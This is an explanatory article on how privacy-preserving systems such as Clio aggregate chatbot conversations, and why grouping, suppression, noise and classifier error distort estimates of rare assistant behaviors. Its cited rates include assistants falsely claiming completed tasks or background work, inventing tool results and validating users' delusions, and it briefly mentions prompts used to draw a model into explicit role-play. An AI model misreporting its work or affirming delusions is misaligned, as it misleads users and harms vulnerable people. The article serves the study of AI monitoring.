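# Privacy-preserving aggregation and its cost to estimates of rare chatbot behaviors

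## Counting chatbot behavior without reading conversations

In aggregate-only analysis, people study chatbot conversations through grouped counts and descriptions, never the conversations themselves. A language model reads each conversation and answers questions about it, and software adds up the answers. The best-documented system is Clio, which the AI company Anthropic published in December 2024 and runs on its own model, Claude. Anthropic (2026) now calls it Anthropic Insights, though papers from the same year use the older name. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system, developed at Google, with a mathematical privacy guarantee.

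The designers of these systems mostly had broad patterns of use in mind. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) reports that web and mobile app development alone made up more than 10% of a sample of one million conversations. Only a very large error could hide a category of 100,000 conversations. But several of the behaviors that safety researchers want to count occur in about one conversation in 10,000, and a privacy measure that barely affects a large category can distort or erase one that small.

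### Why a company wants the rate

A single transcript of a chatbot encouraging a delusion shows that this can happen, but not how often, or whether the newest model does it more than the last one.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company tries to estimate such rates before it releases a model. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, has the unreleased model write a new one, and counts the bad replies. After release, it repeats the count on real traffic and compares the result with its forecast.

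Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give rates that OpenAI measured for its model GPT-5.4. Per 100,000 replies, an automated grader flagged 5.2 for mirroring, reinforcing or escalating delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, 8.3 for falsely claiming to be working in the background, and 259.1 for claiming to have completed a task or answered a question when the model had not. Some rates changed a lot between models. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, misstated or invented tool results rose from 65.0 to 206.8, while false claims of background work fell from 16.0 to 8.3. All of these figures depend on the grader, so they include any errors it made.

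One in 10,000 is 10 per 100,000, so it is a realistic rate to plan for. The unit matters because a conversation often has several turns, which makes the share of conversations with at least one bad reply higher than the share of bad replies.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio on 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. They found what they call severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of the conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. That category covers replies that provide fabricated information as well as replies that confirm delusional beliefs. They calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind.

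Other published figures describe users rather than the assistant. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly users and about 0.01% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania, as The Star reported in *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025). These signs therefore look seven times rarer when counted by message than by weekly user. With roughly 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, which also repeats OpenAI's caution that these are rough estimates.

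### Why so few people may read the conversations

The obvious way to count a behavior is to read a sample of conversations and keep a tally. Tamkin and colleagues give several reasons why Anthropic looked for another method.

Users share sensitive personal and business information with chatbots "under an expectation of privacy", according to *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of how chatbot websites leak conversations to outside trackers. Pictures can be as revealing as text. The Google study *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) examined what people ask an image model to make, but the researchers could not view individual images or conversations. They note that users upload photographs of themselves and their families, and count such images among the most private things people share.

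Reviewers' well-being is also a concern, because the work is repetitive and some of the content is distressing. A search for chatbots encouraging delusions would expose reviewers to people in crisis, since the behavior turns up in their conversations.

There are also too many conversations to read, since users send millions of messages a day. If a behavior occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each would need about 330 hours, or eight working weeks, to find one case on average. Reading 250,000 conversations would take the same reviewer about four years.

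Anthropic also runs Clio to find violations of its policies. For these runs, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the automated privacy check on clusters, and it can link results to individual accounts. A small group of authorized staff may then read flagged conversations under access controls. These runs can investigate rare behavior much further, but they no longer rely only on aggregate data.

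### Open clusters and fixed-label classifiers

Clio's basic unit is the facet, a question that a model or a program answers about every conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives examples such as what task the user is working on and whether the assistant pushes back at any point. The form of the answer determines what kind of result Clio produces.

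For open-ended questions, Claude writes a short answer about each conversation, software groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a title and description for each cluster. The analyst sees the title, the description and the number of conversations in the cluster, but not the conversations, the short answers or the accounts behind them. The system drops clusters that are too small, and the analyst does not see those either.

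A summary of one cluster from Sharma and colleagues illustrates how much detail survives aggregation. It describes an assistant that validated claims of surveillance and persecution over some 30 to 50 or more exchanges per conversation, with emphatic words such as "CONFIRMED", and treated technical glitches and coincidences as evidence of a plot. A model wrote the summary from many conversations, and the phrases in such summaries are illustrative, not verbatim. An analyst cannot tell from it how many of those conversations fit every part of the description.

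Multiple-choice answers need no grouping because the model acts as a fixed-label classifier, assigning each conversation to a category that the researchers defined in advance. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, had Claude rate conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of several scales. The analyst sees the categories, the instructions for choosing among them, and how many conversations fall into each. The analyst can't see which conversations were rated "severe" or read the passages that would show whether the rating was right.

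*SHIP* (2026), which proposes its own system, makes a similar distinction between Clio and Urania, which support exploration with little specified beforehand, and structured approaches, which organize information by chosen attributes. Many studies combine the two. Sharma and colleagues used classifiers to estimate rates, then clustered descriptions of the flagged conversations to see what they contained. For reality distortion, they had 132 cluster descriptions from 7,200 conversations.

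Anthropic also recommends using categorical classifiers to estimate prevalence and open clusters to get a sense of what each category contains. Classifiers are clearly better for measuring a behavior that occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000, but somebody has to think of the behavior first, whereas clusters can reveal a problem that nobody had named.

### Hiding a person in a group

Most of these systems rely on some version of an older idea, k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous when every combination of identifying details in it belongs to at least k people, where identifying details are those that an outsider might already know. Take four invented users:

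| Exact age (withheld) | Published age | Town | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 30–39 | Leeds | Bankruptcy |
| 37 | 30–39 | Leeds | Exam revision |
| 52 | 50–59 | Cardiff | Divorce |
| 58 | 50–59 | Cardiff | Divorce |

With exact ages, anyone who knows that a 34-year-old neighbor in Leeds is in the table learns about the bankruptcy. With age bands, each combination of age band and town fits two people, so k is 2, and the neighbor might equally be the one revising for an exam. But both people in Cardiff asked about divorce, so an outsider who knows that a 52-year-old from Cardiff is in the table still learns the topic, even without knowing which row is theirs.

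Clio applies the idea to clusters by showing only those that meet a minimum group size, counted in both conversations and distinct accounts. This is not formal k-anonymity, which Tamkin and colleagues consider difficult to apply to rich written descriptions. Even a large cluster can have a revealing detail in its title.

Differential privacy is a condition on the procedure that produces the results, not on the published table. It sets a mathematical limit on how much one record, or one user's records, can change the probabilities of the possible results. Systems usually meet this limit by adding random noise, so the protection does not depend on what an outsider already knows, but the published counts are slightly inaccurate.

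### The running example

Suppose an assistant encourages a delusion in one conversation in 10,000, and a company draws 250,000 conversations at random. That sample size is realistic, since Anthropic ran Clio on about 250,000 conversations for each of three outside groups in a 2026 pilot. The groups were a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

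The expected number of cases is 25, but the actual count will vary from one random draw to another. For rare events, the count typically varies by roughly the square root of the expected number, which here is 5, and about 95 draws in 100 would contain between 16 and 35 cases. This assumes that the cases are independent. If a handful of users account for most of them, the count will vary more. To keep the arithmetic simple, the sample in the example contains exactly 25 cases.

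So even a perfect reader with access to every conversation in the sample would know the underlying rate only to within about 20%. That is enough to detect a doubling to 50 cases in a same-sized sample from the next model, but not a rise to 30. A sample four times as large would have 100 expected cases and a sampling error of 10, which halves the relative error to 10%. OpenAI does not expect its simulation method to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and at that rate a sample of 250,000 would contain about one case.

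Classifier mistakes add error beyond sampling error. Suppose the sample of 250,000 conversations contains 25 true cases, and a classifier flags 80 conversations, 20 of them correctly. Its recall, the share of true cases it flags, is 20 out of 25, or 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of conversations without the behavior that it flags, is 60 out of 249,975, or 0.024%. Despite this low rate, its precision, the share of flagged conversations that contain the behavior, is only 25%, and the analyst gets a count of 80 instead of 25.

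Between the 25 real cases and a published figure, the estimate can go wrong in four places: grouping, suppression, added noise and unread labels.

With open clusters, the 25 conversations may not end up together. Some might land in a cluster about spiritual questions and others among thousands of ordinary chats about work or neighbors, in which case no published number would correspond to the behavior.

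Suppression means withholding a category or count because it falls below the minimum group size. It can affect both clusters and classifier tallies. A group of 25 conversations from six accounts may have enough conversations to meet the minimum but too few accounts. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for identifying rare patterns, such as a single example of extreme misuse.

Only systems with differential privacy, such as Urania, add noise. An error of ten conversations would be negligible in a category of 25,000, but it is twice the sampling error in a category of 25.

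Every system of this kind relies on labels that no one checks against the conversations. Anthropic reports that a poorly phrased question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and that these errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying text. In the 2026 pilot, it removed one facet from Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had produced misleading cluster descriptions. A reviewer can at least notice that a description seems suspicious, whereas an incorrect tally of 80 looks the same as a correct one.

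## How Clio turns conversations into published categories

In one of the 25 conversations in the running example, Marta, who lives in Norwich, tells Claude over 14 messages that the streetlights outside her flat flicker in a pattern meant for her, and she asks what it means. Claude replies that the timing is too regular to be chance and helps her decode the pattern. Marta is fictional, but Tamkin and colleagues describe the steps a real conversation would go through and print the main prompts. The model names below are those of the 2024 version.

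### From a conversation to a short answer

Clio starts with a sample of conversations, which Anthropic has drawn in two ways. The first method picks conversations at random, so each has the same chance of being included. The second picks individual replies at random and keeps each conversation up to the latest reply picked, so a conversation with 40 replies has roughly 40 times the chance of a conversation with one. Tamkin and colleagues used the first method for their figures on general usage and the second for their comparison of languages. If a behavior mostly occurs in long conversations, the second method will give a higher rate than the first from the same traffic. It can also cut a transcript off before the behavior appears.

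Analysts interested in only one subject can have Claude screen the sample with a yes-or-no question. Anthropic did this before the 2024 US elections to pick out conversations about politics and voting.

Clio then extracts facets from each conversation. A program handles simple ones, such as the number of turns. For the others, Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, reads the transcript and answers the analyst's question about it. Asked for the user's overall request, it might write that the user wanted help interpreting flickering streetlights as a message. This answer leaves out Marta's name and city because Anthropic tells the model to omit personal details and all proper nouns. It also leaves out Claude's part in the conversation because the question was only about the user's request. An analyst who wants to know what the assistant did has to ask separately, for instance with a multiple-choice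 facet on whether the assistant endorsed an unfounded belief.

Reading the conversations accounts for most of the cost. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run of 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for facet extraction. At that rate, the 250,000 conversations in the running example would cost about $122 for one open-ended facet.

### Grouping similar answers

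To group the open-ended answers by meaning, Clio first turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. An embedding model is trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. Clio uses a public model called all-mpnet-base-v2, which is separate from Claude and produces 768 numbers per answer.

The numbers work like coordinates. Two would place an answer on a flat map, and 768 place it in a 768-dimensional space, where a program can still measure the distance between answers. Marta's answer would probably lie close to one about the meaning of a repeated number and far from one about a bug in a spreadsheet.

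A standard procedure called k-means then divides the answers into *k* clusters, where *k* is a number that Anthropic chooses. The program starts with *k* provisional centers and assigns every answer to the nearest one. It moves each center to the average position of the answers assigned to it, reassigns the answers, and repeats until nothing changes. In doing so, it tries to make this sum small:

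$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here $C_j$ is the set of answers in cluster *j*, $\mu_j$ is their average position, and the term inside the sum is the squared distance between an answer and that average.

The clustering is easy to follow by hand with one coordinate instead of 768. Suppose five answers lie at 1, 2, 9, 10 and 11, and the two starting centers are at 1 and 2. In the first round, the answer at 1 stays alone and the other four join the second center, which moves to their average, 8. The answer at 2 is now closer to the first center, so it switches. The centers move to 1.5 and 10, and no answer changes cluster again.

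K-means assigns every answer to a cluster, even if the answer resembles nothing else in the sample. This is one reason rare behaviors can disappear into larger topics.

Tamkin and colleagues do not publish their values of *k*, because people running coordinated abuse could use them to work out how much activity would escape notice. Their cost estimate assumes an average of 100 conversations per cluster, so a sample of 250,000 would produce 2,500 clusters.

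### Titles, hierarchy and display

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested Clio's privacy on their own copy of the system, which removed undersized clusters before a model wrote any titles.

For each remaining cluster, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, receives 50 random answers from the cluster and, for contrast, 50 answers from other clusters that lie close to this cluster's center. It then writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words. Marta's cluster might get the title "Interpret coincidences and recurring signs". If the cluster holds 400 conversations, 350 of them don't directly affect the wording.

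A large run yields thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds their titles and descriptions and uses k-means to group them into neighborhoods of about 40. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighborhood, removes duplicates, assigns every cluster to the category that fits best, and renames each category to match its contents. Clio repeats this process until the top level is small enough to browse. A three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and ten categories at the top has about 100 categories in the middle.

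Conversations lose much of their detail as Clio groups them into broader categories. In one example from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, a user asked why their crew in an online game wanted ranked matches at times when the top crews were playing. Clio put the conversation in "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings", which came under the top-level category "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment".

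Anthropic's analysts can browse the resulting clusters as a tree or a map and color them by another facet, such as the language of the conversation. According to Anthropic (2026), the outside researchers in the 2026 pilot saw only the final categories and the percentage of conversations in each.

| Step | What carries it out |
|---|---|
| Drawing the sample and formatting transcripts | Program |
| Answering facets | Claude 3 Haiku, or a program for simple counts |
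| Turning answers into embeddings | all-mpnet-base-v2 |
| Forming clusters and applying minimum sizes | Program |
| Writing titles and descriptions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Checking them for private details | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Building the hierarchy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with embeddings and k-means |
| Drawing the map and the tree | Program |

In a public summary, Anthropic describes the process as "powered entirely by Claude, not by human analysts". The absence of human analysts is the important part. Claude does all the reading and writing, but an ordinary clustering program groups the conversations.

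### Four layers of privacy protection

Tamkin and colleagues treat as private any information that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organization, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Clio has four layers of protection against publishing such information.

The first is the instruction that removed Marta's name and city from the short answer. Anthropic includes it only for open-ended questions, since a score from 1 to 5 cannot contain a name.

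The second is the minimum group size, which counts accounts as well as conversations, so 300 conversations about streetlights from Marta alone could not form a visible cluster. By 2026, Anthropic also applied the minimum number of users to intersections, such as the conversations in one cluster that received a particular answer on another facet. It merges some undersized clusters instead of dropping them, so a published cluster can combine unrelated activities.

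The third layer is an instruction to leave private details out of the cluster's title and description. Tamkin and colleagues list this instruction as a separate safeguard, but the fixed prompt text in their appendix does not include it. It may be in the criteria Anthropic adds for each facet.

As a fourth layer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads each title and description and scores it for privacy:

| Score | Meaning |
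|---|---|
| 1 | Identifies an individual or a very small group |
| 2 | Could identify a specific organization, community or school |
| 3 | Narrows identification to a few thousand people |
| 4 | Could identify someone only with substantial extra context |
| 5 | Contains only general information |

Clio removes clusters that score 1 or 2. The score depends on how identifiable people are, not on how sensitive the subject is. The prompt includes an example conversation about severe suicidal thoughts that gets a 5 because it has no identifying details. A cluster about delusions would therefore pass, unless its description mentioned something like a particular housing block in Norwich, in which case Clio would remove the whole cluster, including its count.

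For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic added a human check in which staff read every cluster title and description for problems with quality, privacy and safety before sharing the results. They altered or removed 1.9% of the clusters for Stanford, 3.33% for Oxford and 1.8% for METR. These clusters accounted for about 3% to 4.3% of conversations. The Oxford figure excludes the facet that Anthropic withdrew altogether. Among clusters about misuse, Anthropic withheld only those that described how users got around its safeguards, so a researcher studying that subject would lose much more than these averages suggest.

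### The test on 5,000 conversations

Tamkin and colleagues tested the layers on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. They ran an automated privacy check at three points and counted scores of 1 or 2. About 10% of the raw conversations (roughly 500) got one of these scores. After the first layer reduced each conversation to a short answer, the share fell to about 1.5%, or roughly 75 answers. Almost all of the cluster descriptions, which are what analysts see, scored 5. A few scored 4, and none scored lower.

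This is good evidence that the layers remove most private details from ordinary conversations. It is weaker evidence that no private details get through, because the scores came from the same kind of automated check that Clio uses as its fourth layer. If the model doesn't recognize a type of detail as identifying, both the check and the test will miss it.

The researchers validated the check on 1,237 cluster descriptions. They took 607 harmless ones from a real run and made the other 630 by inserting fictional private details into harmless descriptions. The model classified 98% of the examples correctly. That figure does not separate missed private details from wrongly rejected harmless descriptions, and only the missed details put users at risk.

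The number of clusters also limits what the test can show. At 100 conversations per cluster, a sample of 5,000 would produce only about 50 clusters. Even if none of the 50 descriptions contained private information, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. However, the paper's table of runs lists the privacy sample as 25,000 conversations, not 5,000, which would produce about 250 clusters and lower that limit to about 1.2%.

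The test did not include anyone trying to defeat the protections. Annamalai and colleagues used planted conversations to attack their copy of Clio and extracted private details.

### The minimum sizes that Anthropic has published

Tamkin and colleagues do not say how many accounts or conversations a cluster needs. Anthropic does not give these numbers in its August 2026 appendix either, although it says there that future studies will require substantially more users per cluster.

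Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) do state a minimum in the Anthropic study *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* They used Clio to match conversations to a US government list of nearly 20,000 work tasks, and counted a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. They present this as the rule for their own study, and it applies to categories from an existing list, not to open clusters. The 25 conversations in the running example would meet this minimum if they all fell into one such category and came from at least five accounts.

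Annamalai and colleagues give a minimum of 50 conversations as their own example, not as a figure from Anthropic. Under that minimum, the same 25 would disappear.

Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026), which accompanies a dataset on the economic uses of Claude, gives two more minimums, 200 conversations per country and 100 per region within a country. Anthropic applies them after producing the raw file, to determine which places appear in the processed data. They are not minimums for a topic or a behavior.

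The same dataset has a "not_classified" category that combines data Anthropic filtered out for privacy with conversations it could not classify, so readers cannot tell how much the privacy filter removed.

### Why Clio offers no formal guarantee

The written descriptions that make k-anonymity hard to apply to Clio are also the reason Tamkin and colleagues give for not using differential privacy.

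If each conversation can change a count by at most one, a program can calculate how much noise is needed to hide that change. A title has no comparable limit. Removing Marta's conversation from the sample might shift the boundaries of several clusters or change which 50 answers the title-writing model receives. The model's wording is also partly random. It is therefore hard to calculate how much one conversation changes the probability of each possible title.

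To use k-anonymity, the designers would have to list in advance every detail an outsider could use to identify someone, and in free text almost any phrase could be such a detail.

Urania has a formal guarantee despite this obstacle, but Clio relies on several imperfect layers, in the hope that later ones will stop what earlier ones miss. This works best when the layers fail for different reasons, but three of the four depend on Claude models. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that private details are more likely to survive if the layers' failures are correlated.

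### Research runs and safety runs

Anthropic uses the version of Clio described above for research. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes "a different version of Clio" for enforcing the company's policies. This version has no minimum group sizes or automated check of descriptions, and a few authorized staff can trace its results to accounts and read flagged conversations.

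Safety runs can also cover some traffic from the API, which developers use to connect their own software to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues left that traffic out of their published results.

In one case, a safety run turned up a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic from many different accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded they were working together, and removed them. Anthropic says it does not automatically act against accounts based on a cluster alone.

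Anthropic has also used Clio to look for errors in its safety classifiers. Claude rated 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that the classifiers flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often flagged harmless conversations, including advice on résumés and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. They flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The comparison relies on Claude's ratings being correct, so it can only identify likely errors.

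A safety run might miss some of the 25 conversations in the running example, because k-means could still scatter them across clusters about other subjects. But a cluster of six would remain visible, and an authorized employee who found it suspicious could open the conversations and see what Claude had told Marta. Suppression therefore limits research and published figures much more than it limits Anthropic's enforcement.

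When a research run reveals violations of its policies, Anthropic sends the aggregated results to Safeguards, its enforcement team, for review.

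## How clustering merges, splits and overstates rare behaviors

K-means can pick out 25 answers from 250,000, but usually only if the 25 lie close together and far from everything else. The cases in the running example would probably meet neither condition, because analysts often ask Clio what the user wanted, and an assistant can encourage a delusion in a conversation about streetlights, a neighbor, a phone or a job.

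### Where the centers go

Tamkin and colleagues describe chatbot conversations as a continuous range of types. K-means has to divide this range, and the book chapter *A data distribution view of clustering algorithms* shows that it tends to produce clusters of roughly equal size. According to *Clustering* (2018), a critique of how people use clustering methods, k-means may even split a dense group of points and put distant outliers in the same cluster as one of the pieces.

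A mathematical result explains the even sizes. When there are very many centers in the best possible arrangement, their density follows the density of the data, as *Quantizing Multiple Sources to a Common Cluster Center* (2020) sets out:

$$\lambda(x) \propto f(x)^{\,d/(d+2)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the density of answers around a point $x$, $\lambda(x)$ is the density of centers there, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the exponent is 1/2, so a region with 100 times the density of answers has only 10 times the density of centers. With Clio's 768 dimensions, the exponent is 0.997, and the same region has about 99 times the density of centers. The answers probably vary along far fewer than 768 dimensions, but even with 20 the exponent is 0.91. Each center therefore gets a similar number of answers.

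If clusters averaged 100 conversations each, the sample would have 2,500 centers, and a group of 25 conversations would proportionally get a quarter of a center.

A small group can still get its own center if it is isolated enough. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) shows this with three groups of unequal size. K-means did not recover the groups with three centers, but with six it found the two smaller groups correctly and split the large one into four.

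It is possible to work out roughly how isolated the 25 cases would have to be. Putting *m* answers into a cluster with *n* others, instead of giving each group its own center, raises the total squared distance that k-means tries to keep small by

$$\frac{mn}{m+n}\,D^2$$

where *D* is the distance between the averages of the two groups. Suppose there is one spare center. It could split an ordinary cluster of 100 answers into two halves of 50, which would save 25*s*², where *s* is the distance between the halves. Or it could separate our 25 cases from a cluster that also holds 100 other answers, which would save 20*D*². The second use is better only if *D* is more than about 1.1 times *s*. That is a fairly modest requirement for 25 cases that are all together. But for a single case among 100 other answers, the saving is only 0.99*D*², so the case would have to lie about five times as far away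 as *s*.

Even then, k-means might not find the best arrangement, because it only improves on the centers it starts with. If the program picked 2,500 answers at random as starting centers, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one of the 25 cases was among them.

### Twenty-five cases in 20 topics

Whether the cases are together depends on the facet. Suppose the analyst asks what the user wanted, and the 25 cases end up in 20 topic clusters, 15 with one case each and five with two. The titles and sizes below are invented:

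| Cluster | Conversations | True cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret coincidences and recurring signs | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Resolve disputes with neighbors | 150 | 2 | 1.3% |
| Troubleshoot phones and home internet | 220 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 17 other clusters | 2,230 | 20 | 0.9% |
| Total | 3,000 | 25 | 0.8% |

None of these numbers measures the behavior. An analyst who used the first cluster to estimate it would report 400 conversations, 16 times the true figure, and still miss 23 of the 25 cases. Adding up all 20 clusters would include every case but give a total of 3,000, and the analyst couldn't tell from the results which 20 of the 2,500 clusters to add.

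The titles would not help either. The model that writes them is given 50 answers, and Marta's has a one in eight chance of being among them. Even if it is, the prompt calls for a name that reflects most of the answers, not just one or two, and Marta's answer leaves out how Claude replied.

*Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Google alternative to Clio, gives a similar example with film reviews. A program might sort the reviews neatly by genre, but this would be little help to someone who wanted to know whether the reviewers liked the films, since every genre has good and bad reviews.

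A larger sample does not solve this problem. With 2.5 million conversations, there would be about 250 cases and, at the same average cluster size, 25,000 clusters. The topics would be narrower, but the cases would probably still be a small minority in most of them, because the answers would still describe only the user's request.

A different question might group these conversations together. Tamkin and colleagues point out that the wording of the facet affects what the answers contain, and so which conversations end up near each other. If the analyst asked how the assistant responded to the user's beliefs, Marta's conversation could land next to one about a tapped phone. K-means would then have a reasonable chance of finding the group, but the analyst would already have to suspect that the assistant's responses were worth asking about.

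### One behavior in several clusters, or several in one

In August 2026, Anthropic published the guidance it had written for researchers in its pilot on interpreting open clusters. Several of the problems the guidance describes would arise even with a well-chosen question.

If Claude describes the same behavior in different words, k-means may split it across clusters. Of the 25 cases, Claude might write that the assistant confirmed the user was under surveillance in 11, helped decode hidden messages in eight and agreed that the user had a special mission in six. An analyst would see three small clusters at best, and all three might be removed for falling below the minimum group size.

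Clustering can also merge several distinct behaviors into one cluster, particularly with smaller topics. The 25 cases might share a cluster with tarot readings and plots for conspiracy thrillers, under a title broad enough to cover them all.

Tamkin and colleagues saw both errors when they ran Clio on invented conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put the largest share of requests for help with academic cheating into a category about cheating, but the next largest into one about unethical research and falsified results. It also put many questions about geopolitics into a category called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". The researchers considered most of the groupings sensible, and for broad topics they probably were. But the test datasets averaged about 1,000 conversations per topic, out of roughly 19,500, and included no behavior as rare as one in 10,000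 conversations.

Small error rates hardly matter for a large topic, but the errors can outnumber the true cases of a rare one. When the researchers checked real clusters by hand, an average of 3% of the conversations in each did not clearly belong there. If that rate held across a sample of 250,000, about 7,500 conversations would not clearly belong in their clusters. For a behavior with 25 true cases, that is 300 times as many.

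Anthropic may then combine clusters that are too small to release. Suppose the 11 surveillance conversations formed their own cluster, and Anthropic merged it with 30 conversations about home security cameras and 14 about lost phones. The analyst would see one category of 55 conversations. Unlike dropping the cluster, merging keeps the 11 conversations in the published total, but the analyst still can't tell how many were about surveillance.

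Two runs of Clio on the same data produce different clusters, so running it again would not settle the matter. Claude's wording varies from run to run, and the boundaries that k-means draws may vary too. The 11 conversations might become 19 in a second run if another eight answers happen to use similar words. If the two runs covered different models, the same change would look like a 73% increase in harm. Anthropic warns that differences in cluster size can reflect this randomness instead of real differences in prevalence. Clustering both models' conversations in a single run avoids part of the problem, since the same boundaries apply to both. METR's sample in the pilot would allow this, as it covered the weeks before and after a Claude release.

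Finally, Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster per facet. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, which would be 25,000 conversations in our sample. If Marta had asked about a pasta recipe and a letter to her landlord before she mentioned the streetlights, her whole conversation might count as help with correspondence.

The share could well be higher than 10% for the 25 cases, because long conversations have more room for several subjects. Tamkin and colleagues found that the main fault in Claude's summaries was leaving out requests from long conversations on several topics. The summaries usually kept harmful requests. That would help with someone who asked for a weapon, but Marta's request looks harmless, and the harm is in Claude's reply.

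### When every conversation has to have a problem

The errors described so far mostly hide the behavior, but a badly designed facet can make it look far more common than it is.

If a question requires a judgment about every conversation, Claude will make one, even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a facet about users' attitudes toward running. Claude might conclude that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, on the grounds that reading is sedentary.

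This does more damage when the question is about harm. Suppose an analyst asks what the assistant did wrong in each of the 250,000 conversations and doesn't allow the answer "nothing". The assistant did nothing seriously wrong in most of them, so Claude would report something minor. If Claude reported in 1% of conversations that the assistant accepted the user's beliefs too readily, Clio would have 2,500 answers that sounded like the behavior in the running example, 100 times the number of true cases. The clusters would easily be large enough to publish.

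The language also tends to become harsher as Clio turns individual answers into titles. According to Anthropic, legal guidance can become "uncredentialed legal advice", and merely agreeing with the user can be grouped under "uncritical sycophancy". Even a correct answer given without hedging can count as "overconfidence".

Titles also tend to emphasize the most concerning conversations in a cluster. For example, a cluster might contain 120 conversations in which the assistant sided with users who complained about colleagues, and in ten of them the user believed the colleagues were part of a plot. If the model titled the cluster "Validate users' paranoid beliefs about coworkers", a reader would think the assistant had done that in all 120.

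Anthropic attributes this exaggeration partly to Claude's tendency to name a problem when asked to describe harm, and partly to the prompts, which include a slight preference for clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior. In the 2024 prompts that Tamkin and colleagues published, this preference appears where Claude proposes higher-level categories and removes duplicates, but not where it names the lowest-level clusters. The exaggeration could therefore be worse near the top of the hierarchy, where many readers start.

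These prompts make sense for a safety team, which can open the conversations and discard false alarms. Outside researchers can't do this because they have only each cluster's title and count.

Errors that hide a behavior don't cancel out errors that exaggerate it. In the same sample, a topic facet could scatter all 25 cases across clusters while a facet about the assistant's mistakes could produce 2,500 false positives. An analyst cannot tell how large either error is without reading conversations.

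### Fixed categories for counting

Anthropic has never claimed that open clusters can measure rare behaviors. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Clio is not useful for identifying rare patterns. They listed this as a fundamental limitation, rather than an operational one that better models or prompts might fix. Their example was a single case of extreme misuse, which is much rarer than 25 cases in a sample, so their statement does not by itself rule out finding our group. They also wrote that Clio cannot prove that a behavior is absent.

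In its 2026 guidance, which also covers common behaviors, Anthropic writes that cluster names and descriptions "cannot be used to make strong claims about the prevalence of different harms". It also notes that the 2024 accuracy figures apply to topics, not to judgments about how the model behaved.

It recommends fixed categories for measuring prevalence. In the running example, a researcher could ask whether the assistant endorsed an unfounded belief, with the possible answers "no", "partly" and "clearly". It would then make no difference to the count that the 25 cases were spread over 20 topics, or how Claude phrased a summary. The count would still include the classifier's mistakes, but the researcher would have one number for the behavior.

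For the open clusters that fill in the detail, Anthropic suggests giving Claude a "nothing notable" option or clustering only the conversations that a separate classifier has flagged. Sharma and colleagues took the second approach with 7,200 conversations about reality distortion, and had about 55 conversations for each cluster description.

A rare behavior yields many fewer conversations to cluster. The classifier in the running example flagged 80 conversations, 20 of them correctly, which might be enough for one or two clusters. To collect 7,200 true cases at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a company would need to process at least 72 million conversations.

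Getting the categories right also takes trial and error. Anthropic says its staff revise their questions many times over several weeks. The outside researchers couldn't do that, because each new dataset would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

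### Finding what nobody thought to count

Even with practice, people can't define a category for a behavior nobody has thought of, which is the best argument for keeping open clusters. For example, a classifier that checked one conversation at a time would have had nothing to flag in the coordinated accounts that generated search-engine keywords. The pattern became visible only when Clio grouped the conversations together.

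Tamkin and colleagues report two similar discoveries. In one, many accounts had used the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. In the other, heavy traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude. Some of these operations used formats that simple text matching would have missed.

This is good evidence that Clio can find things its designers did not anticipate, but much weaker evidence that it can find rare behaviors like the one in the running example. The first two discoveries began with large clusters, and coordinated accounts are unusually easy to cluster because they keep asking for nearly the same thing. Marta and the other 24 users have no connection to one another, and their requests differ.

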